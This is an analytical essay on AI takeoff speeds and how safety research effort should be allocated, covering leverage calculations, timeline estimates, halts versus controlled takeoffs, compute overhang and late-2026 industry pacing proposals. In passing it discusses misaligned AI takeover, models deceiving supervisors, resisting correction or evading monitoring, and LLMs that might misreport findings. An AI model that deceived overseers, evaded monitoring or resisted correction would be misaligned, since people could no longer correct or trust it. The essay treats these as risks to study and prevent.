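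Part of Byrnes's forecast now looks wrong. He expected LLMs to remain a research tool, like software libraries, but by late 2026 AI agents were solving famous open problems in mathematics. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped prove in November 2026. Byrnes had used it to show that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward. He could reply that his test for AGI was founding a company and running it without human help, which is not the same as proving theorems.

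The same progress makes another part of his scenario more plausible, because AI that can prove such theorems might also discover the new learning method. Byrnes says he is not sure he would care who discovered it, but it matters a good deal to today's researchers. If LLMs run the experiments that lead to brain-like AI, people will need to know whether those LLMs report what they find, so work on making them trustworthy would keep much of its value.

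### What researchers work on

Conference papers show a strong drift toward work that produces measurable results. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Within safety, the share on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents are and how they could be aligned, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Converting the shares into approximate numbers of papers makes the fall look less like a retreat:

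| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,290 |
| Interpretability | 19 | 420 |
| Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

Agent foundations stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew. That fits Wentworth's account, but conference papers are a poor measure of this work because much of it appears only online. They also don't show why the rest of the field grew. Researchers may have wanted quick results, or moved to LLMs because these had become powerful and widely used. Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

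Staff estimates show a similar pattern. Arb Research's figures for eight theoretical lines of work add up to between 14 and 73 people, some of whom may be counted more than once. The review has no estimate for agent foundations itself. Iterative alignment has about seven times as many people as the higher figure, although its total includes company teams whose job is partly to make products work well.

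The review's website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts research agendas by the problems they target, and by this measure the field looks less inclined to avoid hard problems. It counts 29 agendas on goals that go wrong in new situations and 26 on superintelligence fooling its human supervisors, both central worries for people who expect trial and error to fail. Only six deal with AI that resists correction, and none with the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check. An agenda can also target a problem without making progress on it. The review acknowledges that it mostly captures problems people can already write papers about, so its counts also favor work that is easier to study.

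AI companies' research leans toward what they can study before release. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches. They also found two approaches that academics and civil society had explored but on which the companies had published nothing. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. Over time, the companies concentrated more on alignment and testing and less on problems that appear after release, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

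Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to publicize harm from their own products, and that outside researchers can't get the data to study it. Both explanations are plausible, but counting papers can't confirm them.

Persuasion, misinformation and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would matter a great deal in a slow takeoff, but they aren't easy to study by testing a model in a laboratory. This complicates the idea that research drifts toward slow takeoff because it is easier to study. Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly. Researchers seem to favor whatever they can measure on a current model, which leaves out much of what could go wrong in a slow takeoff and most of what could go wrong in a fast one. None of these surveys records how fast researchers expect takeoff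 to be, so they can't show whether anyone chose a project because of that expectation.

### The case for looking where the light is

One reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easier to study, is just sensible attention to tractability. If the solution could lie anywhere and most directions are too hard to study, it is reasonable to start with the tractable ones.

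Work on answerable questions can also make progress on hard problems that seem unsolvable in theory. Another critic thought Wentworth was far too sure that Alice was right to give up. The traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is believed to have no fast general solution, but special cases can still be easy. Similarly, there may be no method that gets the truth out of every possible AI, but there could be one that works on the neural networks people actually build, and nobody would find it if everyone stopped at the theoretical objection.

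Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that people may get only one chance to align the first AI that could take over, but they can still learn about alignment beforehand. They can build small-scale versions of the failures they fear and try to fix them. He added that nothing will force them to do this or show them which versions resemble the real danger. Experiments are therefore useful even for a fast takeoff, if researchers design them around failures they expect later and don't just fix whatever goes wrong today.

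Theorists can be biased toward what is easy to study too, choosing a problem because it suits the available mathematics. They also get weaker feedback. If debate doesn't work on real models, Bob has a good chance of finding out, but someone who spends ten years refining a definition of agency may never learn that no real AI fits it. One reviewer thought most of Wentworth's post was someone who likes physics-style research complaining that others have different tastes.

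Online discussion may lean toward fast takeoff while the field as a whole leans toward slow takeoff. One commenter said that the focus on worlds where trial and error fails is common on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth posts, but much less so among company alignment teams and funders. People could therefore conclude that the field is preoccupied with fast takeoffs or that it ignores them, depending on whether they read the forum or count staff.

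### Telling a bias from a sound preference

A preference for tractable work is sound if the extra progress makes up for the chance that the results won't apply when they are needed. Suppose experiments on current models are 20 times as tractable as theory, and that theory always applies. With equal numbers of researchers on each, an extra person would do more good on experiments if the results had more than a 5% chance of applying to the dangerous systems. But if ten times as many people already work on experiments and returns are logarithmic, that threshold rises to 50%.

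A researcher could have been right to choose alignment experiments in 2015, when few people were running them, but could be wrong to make the same choice for the same reasons today. The strongest version of Wentworth's complaint is that funders and researchers respond to how tractable a problem is but not enough to how many people are already working on it.

Researchers could partly test whether their results carry over by predicting, before a new generation of models comes out, which findings will still hold, and then checking. If most findings still held after the change from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, for example, that would be some reason to trust them through another change of similar size, but weaker evidence that they would hold after a jump to brain-like AI.

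Another sign is whether researchers abandon work that produces output but doesn't help. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results with them on practical tasks and made them a lower priority. A team that only wanted visible output had little reason to do that. Yet Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on this kind of method that year, and listed 44 outputs, more than for any other kind of interpretability. Some of this work was trying to fix the problems, so these numbers alone don't show that researchers were ignoring the poor results.

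Funders could learn more by changing what they reward. After months of work, Alice better understands why an important problem is hard, and sharing that could save the next person from repeating her work. If a funder would renew Bob's grant for a minor result but not Alice's for a careful account of why her approach failed, it is selecting for visible progress, whatever it believes about takeoff.

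## Is safety work most valuable at intermediate takeoff speeds?

Safety work could be most valuable between the extremes. On this hypothesis, people will almost certainly lose in a very fast takeoff, so extra work on it changes little. Extra work also changes little in a very slow takeoff, which will probably go well or at least have plenty of people working on it. A takeoff of a few years might be long enough for good work to make a difference and short enough that others won't do all of it.

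The idea appeared early, in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014). One commenter suggested that it might be best to focus on scenarios in which human-level AI takes over within a few years, mainly because takeoffs of months or less seemed very unlikely. The commenter also saw a possible advantage in being the first to shape how society approaches a slower takeoff. If fast takeoffs are about 30% likely, the main reason is much weaker, and the hypothesis has to rest on leverage rather than probability.

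According to the reply, the answer depends on both leverage and likelihood, and a numerical analysis had not yet been done. The 2017 reply about success curves, from the same discussion, suggests that if the value of safety work peaks, the peak is probably nearer the hard end than an even chance of success.

### Three worlds

We can test the hypothesis with the earlier formula that combines the logistic curve with logarithmic returns, in which leverage is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*)/*R*. Suppose three takeoff speeds are equally likely:

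| | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success (*P*) | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Total work (*R*, researcher-years) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| *P*(1 − *P*)/*R* | 0.0000196 | 0.000025 | 0.0000009 |

Added safety work is worth the most in the intermediate world, but only about 28% more than in the fast world. It is worth far less in the slow world, mostly because many people already work on safety there. The slow world's high chance of success cuts the value of added work to about a third of what it would be if success and failure were equally likely, while its larger workforce cuts it to a tenth of the value in the intermediate world.

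The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The fast world becomes the better target if its chance of success is above about 2.6%, or if the intermediate world gets more than about 12,800 researcher-years. Nobody can estimate the chance of surviving a fast takeoff precisely enough to tell 2% from 3%.

Choosing different numbers for the intermediate world can't help much, because *P*(1 − *P*) is never more than 0.25 and the example already uses that maximum. If the two worlds are equally likely, the intermediate one can be the better target only if the fast world's chance of success is below these limits:

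| Work in the intermediate world, relative to the fast one | Fast world's chance of success must be below |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 15% |
| 3 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.6% |
| 30 times | 0.8% |
| 100 times | 0.25% |

So the hypothesis needs fast takeoffs to be nearly hopeless, or intermediate ones to be only slightly more crowded.

Other assumptions strengthen the case for intermediate speeds. If returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), the intermediate world's advantage in the example grows from 28% to a factor of four, and the fast world needs a chance of about 9% to match it. Unequal probabilities can also strengthen the case. If fast takeoffs are 30% likely, intermediate ones 40% and slow ones 30%, work on the intermediate world is worth 1.7 times as much as work on the fast one, and the cutoff rises from 2.6% to about 3.5%.

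Real takeoffs also aren't limited to the example's three speeds. If a single curve relates the amount of work to the chance of success in its fast and intermediate worlds, ten times as much work multiplies the odds of success by 49. An added researcher-year is then most valuable at a total of about 4,500 researcher-years, where the chance of success is about 20%. Its value there is nearly 50% higher than in the intermediate world. This agrees with the 2017 reply, but a single curve is a simplification because takeoff speed affects the chance of success through more than the amount of work.

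### Forethought's comparison of timelines

Forethought tried to find the point of greatest leverage in its January 2026 note on timelines, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

*takeover impact* = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

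*trajectory impact* = increase in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Monitoring a model that might rebel matters mainly for its takeover impact. Preventing a small group from using obedient AI to seize power matters for its trajectory impact, and it achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI R&D:

| By the end of | Likely leader | The world by then | Takeoff |
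| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much like early 2026, with little AI outside the software industry and no binding treaty | Rapid and driven mostly by software |
| 2035 | Probably still the United States, possibly China | Used to AI at the 2026 level or better | Probably slower |
| 2045 | The United States and China about equally likely | AI is part of most of the economy | Probably slower still, perhaps with time to use a lot of human-level AI labor |

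Takeoff gets slower down the table for two reasons. First, AI can improve itself through feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. The faster loops will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is more likely to run on them. Second, if each step in intelligence is difficult or expensive, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, separately estimated the value of a future without AI takeover. For simplicity, they assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires getting past four obstacles. Each probability below is conditional on success in the rows above it.

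| | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No war, pandemic or other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They think well about their values and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
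| Value of the future (published result) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Mia thinks the future is worth about four or five times as much as Will does in most of these cases. That matters little here because the choice between dates depends on ratios, and both put 2035 first. If an effort would lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would be better spent on the 2027 scenario only if it lowered the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's estimates, or 1.54 on Will's. For the 2045 scenario, the thresholds are 1.93 points on Mia's estimates and 1.58 on Will's.

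The 0.14 for 2045 looks like a mistake. Multiplying Mia's four probabilities gives 0.16, which lowers the 93% to about 75%. The order of the dates doesn't change.

The thresholds are useful only with a guess about how much risk a person or a dollar can remove. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet the threshold for 2027, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives that soon. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively by then, with no time to build organizations and train staff. Funders should therefore focus on timelines closer to 2035, when there would be more projects to pay for and perhaps AI workers to hire. Overall, Forethought places the greatest leverage for preventing takeover at timelines of two to ten years, with direct work favoring the shorter timelines and funding the longer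 ones.

For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favors focusing on timelines longer than ten years. It expects AI takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. Mia and Will were unsure whether those improvements would be easier or harder to make. People would understand the problems better by then, but today's safety researchers might have less influence, especially if governments or Chinese companies were running the leading projects.

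They have little confidence in the numbers, and Mia calls several of her inputs "illegible guesses". Both at first expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, but changed their minds, partly because they had underestimated how much longer timelines raise the chance of Chinese dominance. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. They think the main lesson is the need to count the value of the future at all.

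### What carries over to takeoff speed

Much of the peak in 2035 comes from the scenario's date rather than its takeoff speed, so it supports intermediate takeoffs less than it appears to. This is clearest in Mia's estimate for concentration of power, which she breaks into parts. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such an advantage would leave a handful of people in control about half the time. Across the same scenarios, the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage falls from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the chance of a coup given that advantage falls from 22% to 10% to 7%.

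| Source of extreme concentration of power | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| United States | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 24% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Total if each country's chance of dominance stayed at its 2027 level | 24% | 13.5% | 11% |

The last row removes the shift toward China. Without that shift, the risk no longer peaks partway through but falls steadily from the earliest date to the latest. Mia's reasons for the falling risk of a coup include slower takeoff and a better-prepared world. A five-year takeoff starting in 2028 would give China a little more time to catch up, but far less than 18 years.

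The safety field would also grow less during a short takeoff. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by two to six between 2027 and 2035, but would grow by at most about 56% during a two-year takeoff.

The difference between people and money carries over better. An extra dollar is probably most valuable at a slower takeoff speed than an extra expert is.

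The answer also depends on whether the work aims to prevent takeover or improve the trajectory. The value of work on preventing takeover is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, so it is small when success is nearly certain. The value of work on the trajectory is proportional to *P*, so other things equal, it is always higher in a safer world. The next table applies this to the three-world example, assuming logarithmic returns and equal tractability, with the fast world set to 1.

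| Kind of work | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing takeover | 1 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Improving the trajectory, with the same workforces as before | 1 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Improving the trajectory, with equally little work in every world | 1 | 25 | 45 |

The middle row is the best case for an intermediate peak, and the fast world needs a 5% chance of success to match it. In the bottom row, the peak moves to the slow world. That row is plausible for problems such as concentration of power, which companies have little reason to solve, but it assumes that a slow takeoff leaves as much to fix as a faster one. If competition between many developers already prevents most attempts to seize power, the slow world's figure is too high.

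### Success and lead time

The 2%, 50% and 90% in the example are invented. The hypothesis needs a curve showing how the chance of success rises with lead time, the months or years that a developer or group of states can spend on safety before rivals catch up.

The closest thing to such a curve comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, compared that plan with several alternatives, all starting in early 2029. The estimates in the first three columns are from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Takeoff here means the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. The last two columns follow from these estimates if we assume that a great future requires avoiding a takeover and that *P*(1 − *P*) measures how much added work helps.

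| Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future if takeover is avoided | Value of preventing takeover before crowding, relative to one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% | 1.6 |

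Added safety work is most valuable in a takeoff of a year and a half, but the peak is almost flat. Before we allow for how many other people are working on the problem, added work is worth about the same in a takeoff of just over a year as in one of six years. Once we do, it is usually worth more in the shorter takeoff. If a 1.5-year takeoff attracts more than 1.8 times as much safety work as a one-year takeoff, and the two are equally likely, an extra researcher does more good in the one-year case.

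The rows differ in more than time, which limits what they can show about the effect of time alone. Going from one year to 1.1 years adds only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of that gain must come from what developers do with the time. In the one-year plan they race at nearly full speed and may spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety, while in the next plan the leading developer gives up part of its lead for safety. The six-year plan adds international verification and makes nearly all AI research public. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that the six-year plan is substantially better than the others.

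Every plan starts in 2029, so the fourth column is a rough check on Forethought's peak. With the starting date fixed, the value of the future given no takeover tends to rise with the length of the takeoff, except for a dip at two to three years, where the plan involves sabotaging China's AI projects. We would expect this pattern if Forethought's peak came mainly from differences in starting dates.

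The estimates don't cover takeoffs shorter than about a year, where they would be most useful for testing the hypothesis. An intermediate takeoff with ten times the workforce is the better target only if the chance of success falls from Lifland's 25% at one year to less than 3% in a fast takeoff. That seems plausible for a takeoff of a few days, but less so for one of nine months, unless the last few months of a one-year takeoff make nearly all the difference.

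At the slow end, forecasters disagree about how much danger would remain. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% in the plan with ten years of lead time, compared with 75% in the plan with the least political will. Lifland's figure for six years is 28%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the *AI 2040* plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, though total catastrophe isn't quite the same as takeover. The gap between 7% and 28% matters because added work to prevent takeover is worth about three times as much at the higher risk.

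All three figures also assume rival countries cooperate closely. According to the interview, the *AI 2040* team gives something like its plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If takeoff were slow only because better AI proved difficult to build, that cooperation would be missing, and the takeoff could easily be more dangerous than any of these estimates suggest.

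## Should effort go into slowing the takeoff itself?

Companies and governments partly determine the speed of takeoff, and safety work can influence them, so funders can try to change that speed as well as prepare for it. This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord allowed technical researchers to assume a fast takeoff but warned strategists against doing so.

Technical work can affect takeoff speed too. A method that gets good safety research out of a model may also get better capabilities research out of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that even warnings about self-improving AI could encourage people to build it, by drawing attention to its power.

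### What a change of speed is worth

The calculation of a project's value needs one more term. If a good outcome is equally valuable in both worlds, it is:

*value of changing the speed* = *probability moved from the fast world to the slower one* × (*chance of success in the slower world* − *chance of success in the fast world*)

Suppose a fast takeoff is 30% likely and goes well 10% of the time, while a slow one goes well 80% of the time. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance of things going well by 0.7 points. A project that helps only in fast takeoffs would have to raise the chance of those going well from 10% to about 12.3% to achieve as much.

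We can also compare safety research for a fast takeoff with work on slowing AI per researcher-year. If the fast world gets 1,000 researcher-years of work and doubling that would double the odds of success, another 100 researcher-years would raise the overall chance of success by about 0.27 percentage points. Spending those 100 researcher-years on slowing AI would do as much good if it lowered the probability of a fast takeoff by about 0.4 points. Nobody has measured how much policy advice or research on verifying treaties changes that probability, and some efforts might raise it.

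Success at one kind of work also changes the value of the others. If the probability of a fast takeoff fell from 30% to 20%, work that helps only in fast takeoffs would lose a third of its value, and work that helps only in slow ones would gain a seventh. If research raised the chance of surviving a fast takeoff from 10% to 40%, each percentage point of probability moved from fast to slow takeoff would add 0.4 points to the overall chance of survival instead of 0.7. Slowing AI is therefore partly a substitute for preparing for a fast takeoff, and it makes preparing for a slow one more valuable. But a single funder is unlikely to shift the probabilities by ten points, so in practice the two kinds of work compete mostly for money and staff.

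The formula overstates the value of slowing in one respect. When people hold back a takeoff, anyone who breaks the rules can still take the fast route, which isn't available when takeoff is slow because AI is hard to improve. Suppose a held-back takeoff has a 60% chance of going well if the limits last but only a 5% chance if they collapse. It is then better than a fast takeoff with a 10% chance of going well if the limits have more than about a 9% chance of lasting. That threshold is low, but a slowdown that was sure to collapse would reduce the chance of success from 10% to 5%.

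### A controlled takeoff or a halt

People who want a slower takeoff disagree about whether AI should keep improving in the meantime. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon and sets out stages leading up to it.

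The AI Futures Project recommends a controlled takeoff, which it calls Plan A. *AI 2040* presents this plan, in which a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research but lets progress continue at roughly its historical pace. Frontier training centers publish their training methods and alignment techniques, and several countries keep AI of comparable strength. If the deal breaks down, the computing power built under it is destroyed, in some cases through kill switches that the rival controls.

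The main argument for letting AI improve is that stronger AI can do more of the safety research. Under a related plan, a company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals would save most of that lead until AI can take over this research, because a month of delay then produces more research than an earlier one. The plan makes an exception for a rival that advances mainly by stealing the leader's models. Such a rival slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader can slow down early while losing almost none of its lead.

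Supporters of a halt reply that an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, further AI progress increases risk without giving safety researchers help they can use.

The choice also depends on how long an agreement can last. A Plan A supporter reported that such agreements often broke down in wargames, and gave this as the main reason for not wanting to wait 30 years. The table shows how much the annual risk of a breakdown matters, assuming any breakdown ends in failure.

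| Chance of breakdown each year | A ten-year agreement lasts | A thirty-year agreement lasts | A ten-year controlled takeoff beats a perfect thirty-year halt if its own chance of success is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 36% |

If an agreement has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, even a halt that would guarantee success if it held is worse than a fairly risky controlled takeoff. At 1% a year, the controlled takeoff has to be quite safe to be the better choice. This comparison assumes that every breakdown is fatal, which is probably less true of a halt, since AI would be weaker when the agreement failed and people might have learned something in the meantime. But a secret project could matter more during a halt. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant noted that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little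 advantage under Plan A, where everyone has plenty of AI, but might give it a real advantage if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

Supporters of a halt also think the two plans are more alike than they look. MIRI's agreement sets up an international body that could allow development to resume once someone had a credible safety case, and the takeoff after that could be slow. In their view, a government that had carried out all of Plan A would be only two or three steps from a halt. The Plan A supporter was unconvinced, partly because MIRI's agreement would also slow ordinary alignment research. He was sympathetic to waiting until people had found ways to make themselves smarter, and saw that as Plan A's fallback if controlling AI fails.

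A funder can pay for the first steps, such as ways to check what is running in a data center, without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more for technical research. Methods for monitoring AI researchers and checking their results become more valuable under Plan A, because the whole plan relies on them. Under a halt, much of that work would go unused for decades, but people would have enough time to develop theory that doesn't require stronger AI.

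### Unused computing power

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted AGI soon and a slow takeoff afterwards, partly because starting early would leave less computing power unused. Chips get better and more plentiful every year. If the first AGI needs most of the chips its developer can get, the developer can't suddenly run a thousand times as many copies, and further progress has to wait for more chips. If developers stop for ten years while chipmakers carry on, the first AGI might need only a small share of the chips available, and its developer could scale it up almost at once. Altman also expected coordination to be easier early on. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier in 2023, and more might join later.

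A simple model shows when a delay makes takeoff faster. Suppose that takeoff requires ten doublings of effective computing power, and that better chips and better software each supply one doubling a year. Without a halt, takeoff lasts five years. Now suppose developers halt for three years just before takeoff, then use everything they have stored up at once.

| What continues during the halt | Length of takeoff afterwards | Time from start of halt to end of takeoff | The halt is worthwhile if a halted year is worth at least |
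| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 years | 8 years | Anything at all |
| Chip production | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | Half a takeoff year |
| Chip production and software research | 2 years | 5 years | A full takeoff year |

In the bottom row, the halt does not delay superintelligence, and it leaves people only two years, instead of five, with the systems they most need to study. The middle row matches a rough estimate from the online debate over Altman's argument, that a six-month pause loses about three months later on.

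Safety work probably becomes more valuable as danger approaches. One commenter guessed that most of the safety field's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done near the end. At that rate, the halt in the middle row would do more harm than good. But the value of a halted year depends on the AI that people can study during it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of existing models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

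Altman's argument had other problems. Companies in 2023 were far from the limit of what they could spend on chips, so an AGI built then would also have had plenty of room to grow. Hurrying also raises demand for chips, and chip production isn't fixed. It depends on a fragile supply chain that a few countries could slow down. And if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, takeoff could be fast on whatever chips exist, so hurrying would only bring it sooner.

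One commenter who defended hurrying AI development imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, unused computing power matters a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is then 25% with hurrying and 3% without it. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

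### The proposals of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers commit to limits based on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

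On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause hurt it competitively. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

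These are limits on how capable AI becomes, and they slow takeoff only if companies have to spend time below each one. That time would depend on how quickly safety researchers reached the next milestone, so companies would have a commercial reason to fund work on problems that customers never notice, such as hidden misalignment. They would also have a reason to accept weak evidence that they had reached the milestone, so the lack of a referee is a serious problem.

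Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on pretraining loss. First, as already described, loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Second, developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capabilities, its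 ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one in eight, its loss is 2.08. If another model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, it predicts the word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69.

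In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared test. They worry more about unused progress. If a limit stops large training runs but not research, better algorithms pile up, and a company that leaves the agreement or a thief who steals the algorithms could advance very quickly. This is close to the bottom row of the table on halts. They add that almost every kind of slowdown stores up some means of speeding up later. For instance, companies that move chips from capabilities research to other uses can move them back. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

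Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they would be much more enthusiastic if the limits also covered research on better algorithms. The stored progress makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and companies might lift the limits gradually.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but supports a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, his company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

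Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting periods absurdly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 when it needs to stop. If, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, the waiting periods would add 84 days. That would lengthen a six-month takeoff by almost half and a six-year takeoff by about 4%, so the rule has proportionally more effect when takeoff is fast.

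But 14 days is far less than the four months OpenAI needed to get from the July attack to its November stopping system. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. If it grew to four months, the waits across six generations would add two years, turning a six-month takeoff into an intermediate one of two and a half years. Work on finding and fixing failures would then be worth much more, because people would have time to use it. But rivals would also have to wait, or a less careful company would take the lead.

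Some of the work needed to make rivals wait is useful even if they refuse. Evaluators with employee-like access to a company can check whether it is keeping to a speed limit, and they can also spot a dangerous model during a fast takeoff. Better security stops a thief from using algorithms that a careful company has held back, and it protects that company's lead if there is no agreement. A campaign for a treaty is less useful if the treaty fails, so it competes more directly with work that treats the speed of takeoff as fixed.

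## How should the field divide its effort across takeoff speeds?

The question so far has mostly been where one more researcher or dollar would do the most good. The answer changes as people act on it, because everyone who joins a neglected problem makes it a little less neglected. This effect is small enough for one researcher to ignore, but a large funder or the whole safety field has to account for it. When returns diminish, a field will often do best with a mix of work on fast and slow takeoff, even if each person in it should specialize.

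### Splitting a budget

Suppose the field has 1,000 researcher-years to place. A fast takeoff is 20% likely and a slow one 80% likely, and work on the fast world is half as tractable. Multiplying probability by tractability gives a weight of 0.1 for the fast world and 0.8 for the slow one. Other people will do 100 researcher-years of work in the fast world and 5,000 in the slow world whatever the field does. With logarithmic returns, the field wants to maximize

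0.1 × ln(100 + *F*) + 0.8 × ln(5,000 + *S*)

where *F* and *S* are the researcher-years it puts into each world, adding up to 1,000.

The first researcher-year is worth 0.1/100 = 0.001 in the fast world and 0.8/5,000 = 0.00016 in the slow one, so it should go to the fast world. The next 524 should go there too, bringing the fast world's total to 625 researcher-years, at which point one more is worth the same in either world. The field should divide the remaining 475 in proportion to the weights, with one going to the fast world for every eight to the slow one. The best split is therefore about 578 fast and 422 slow.

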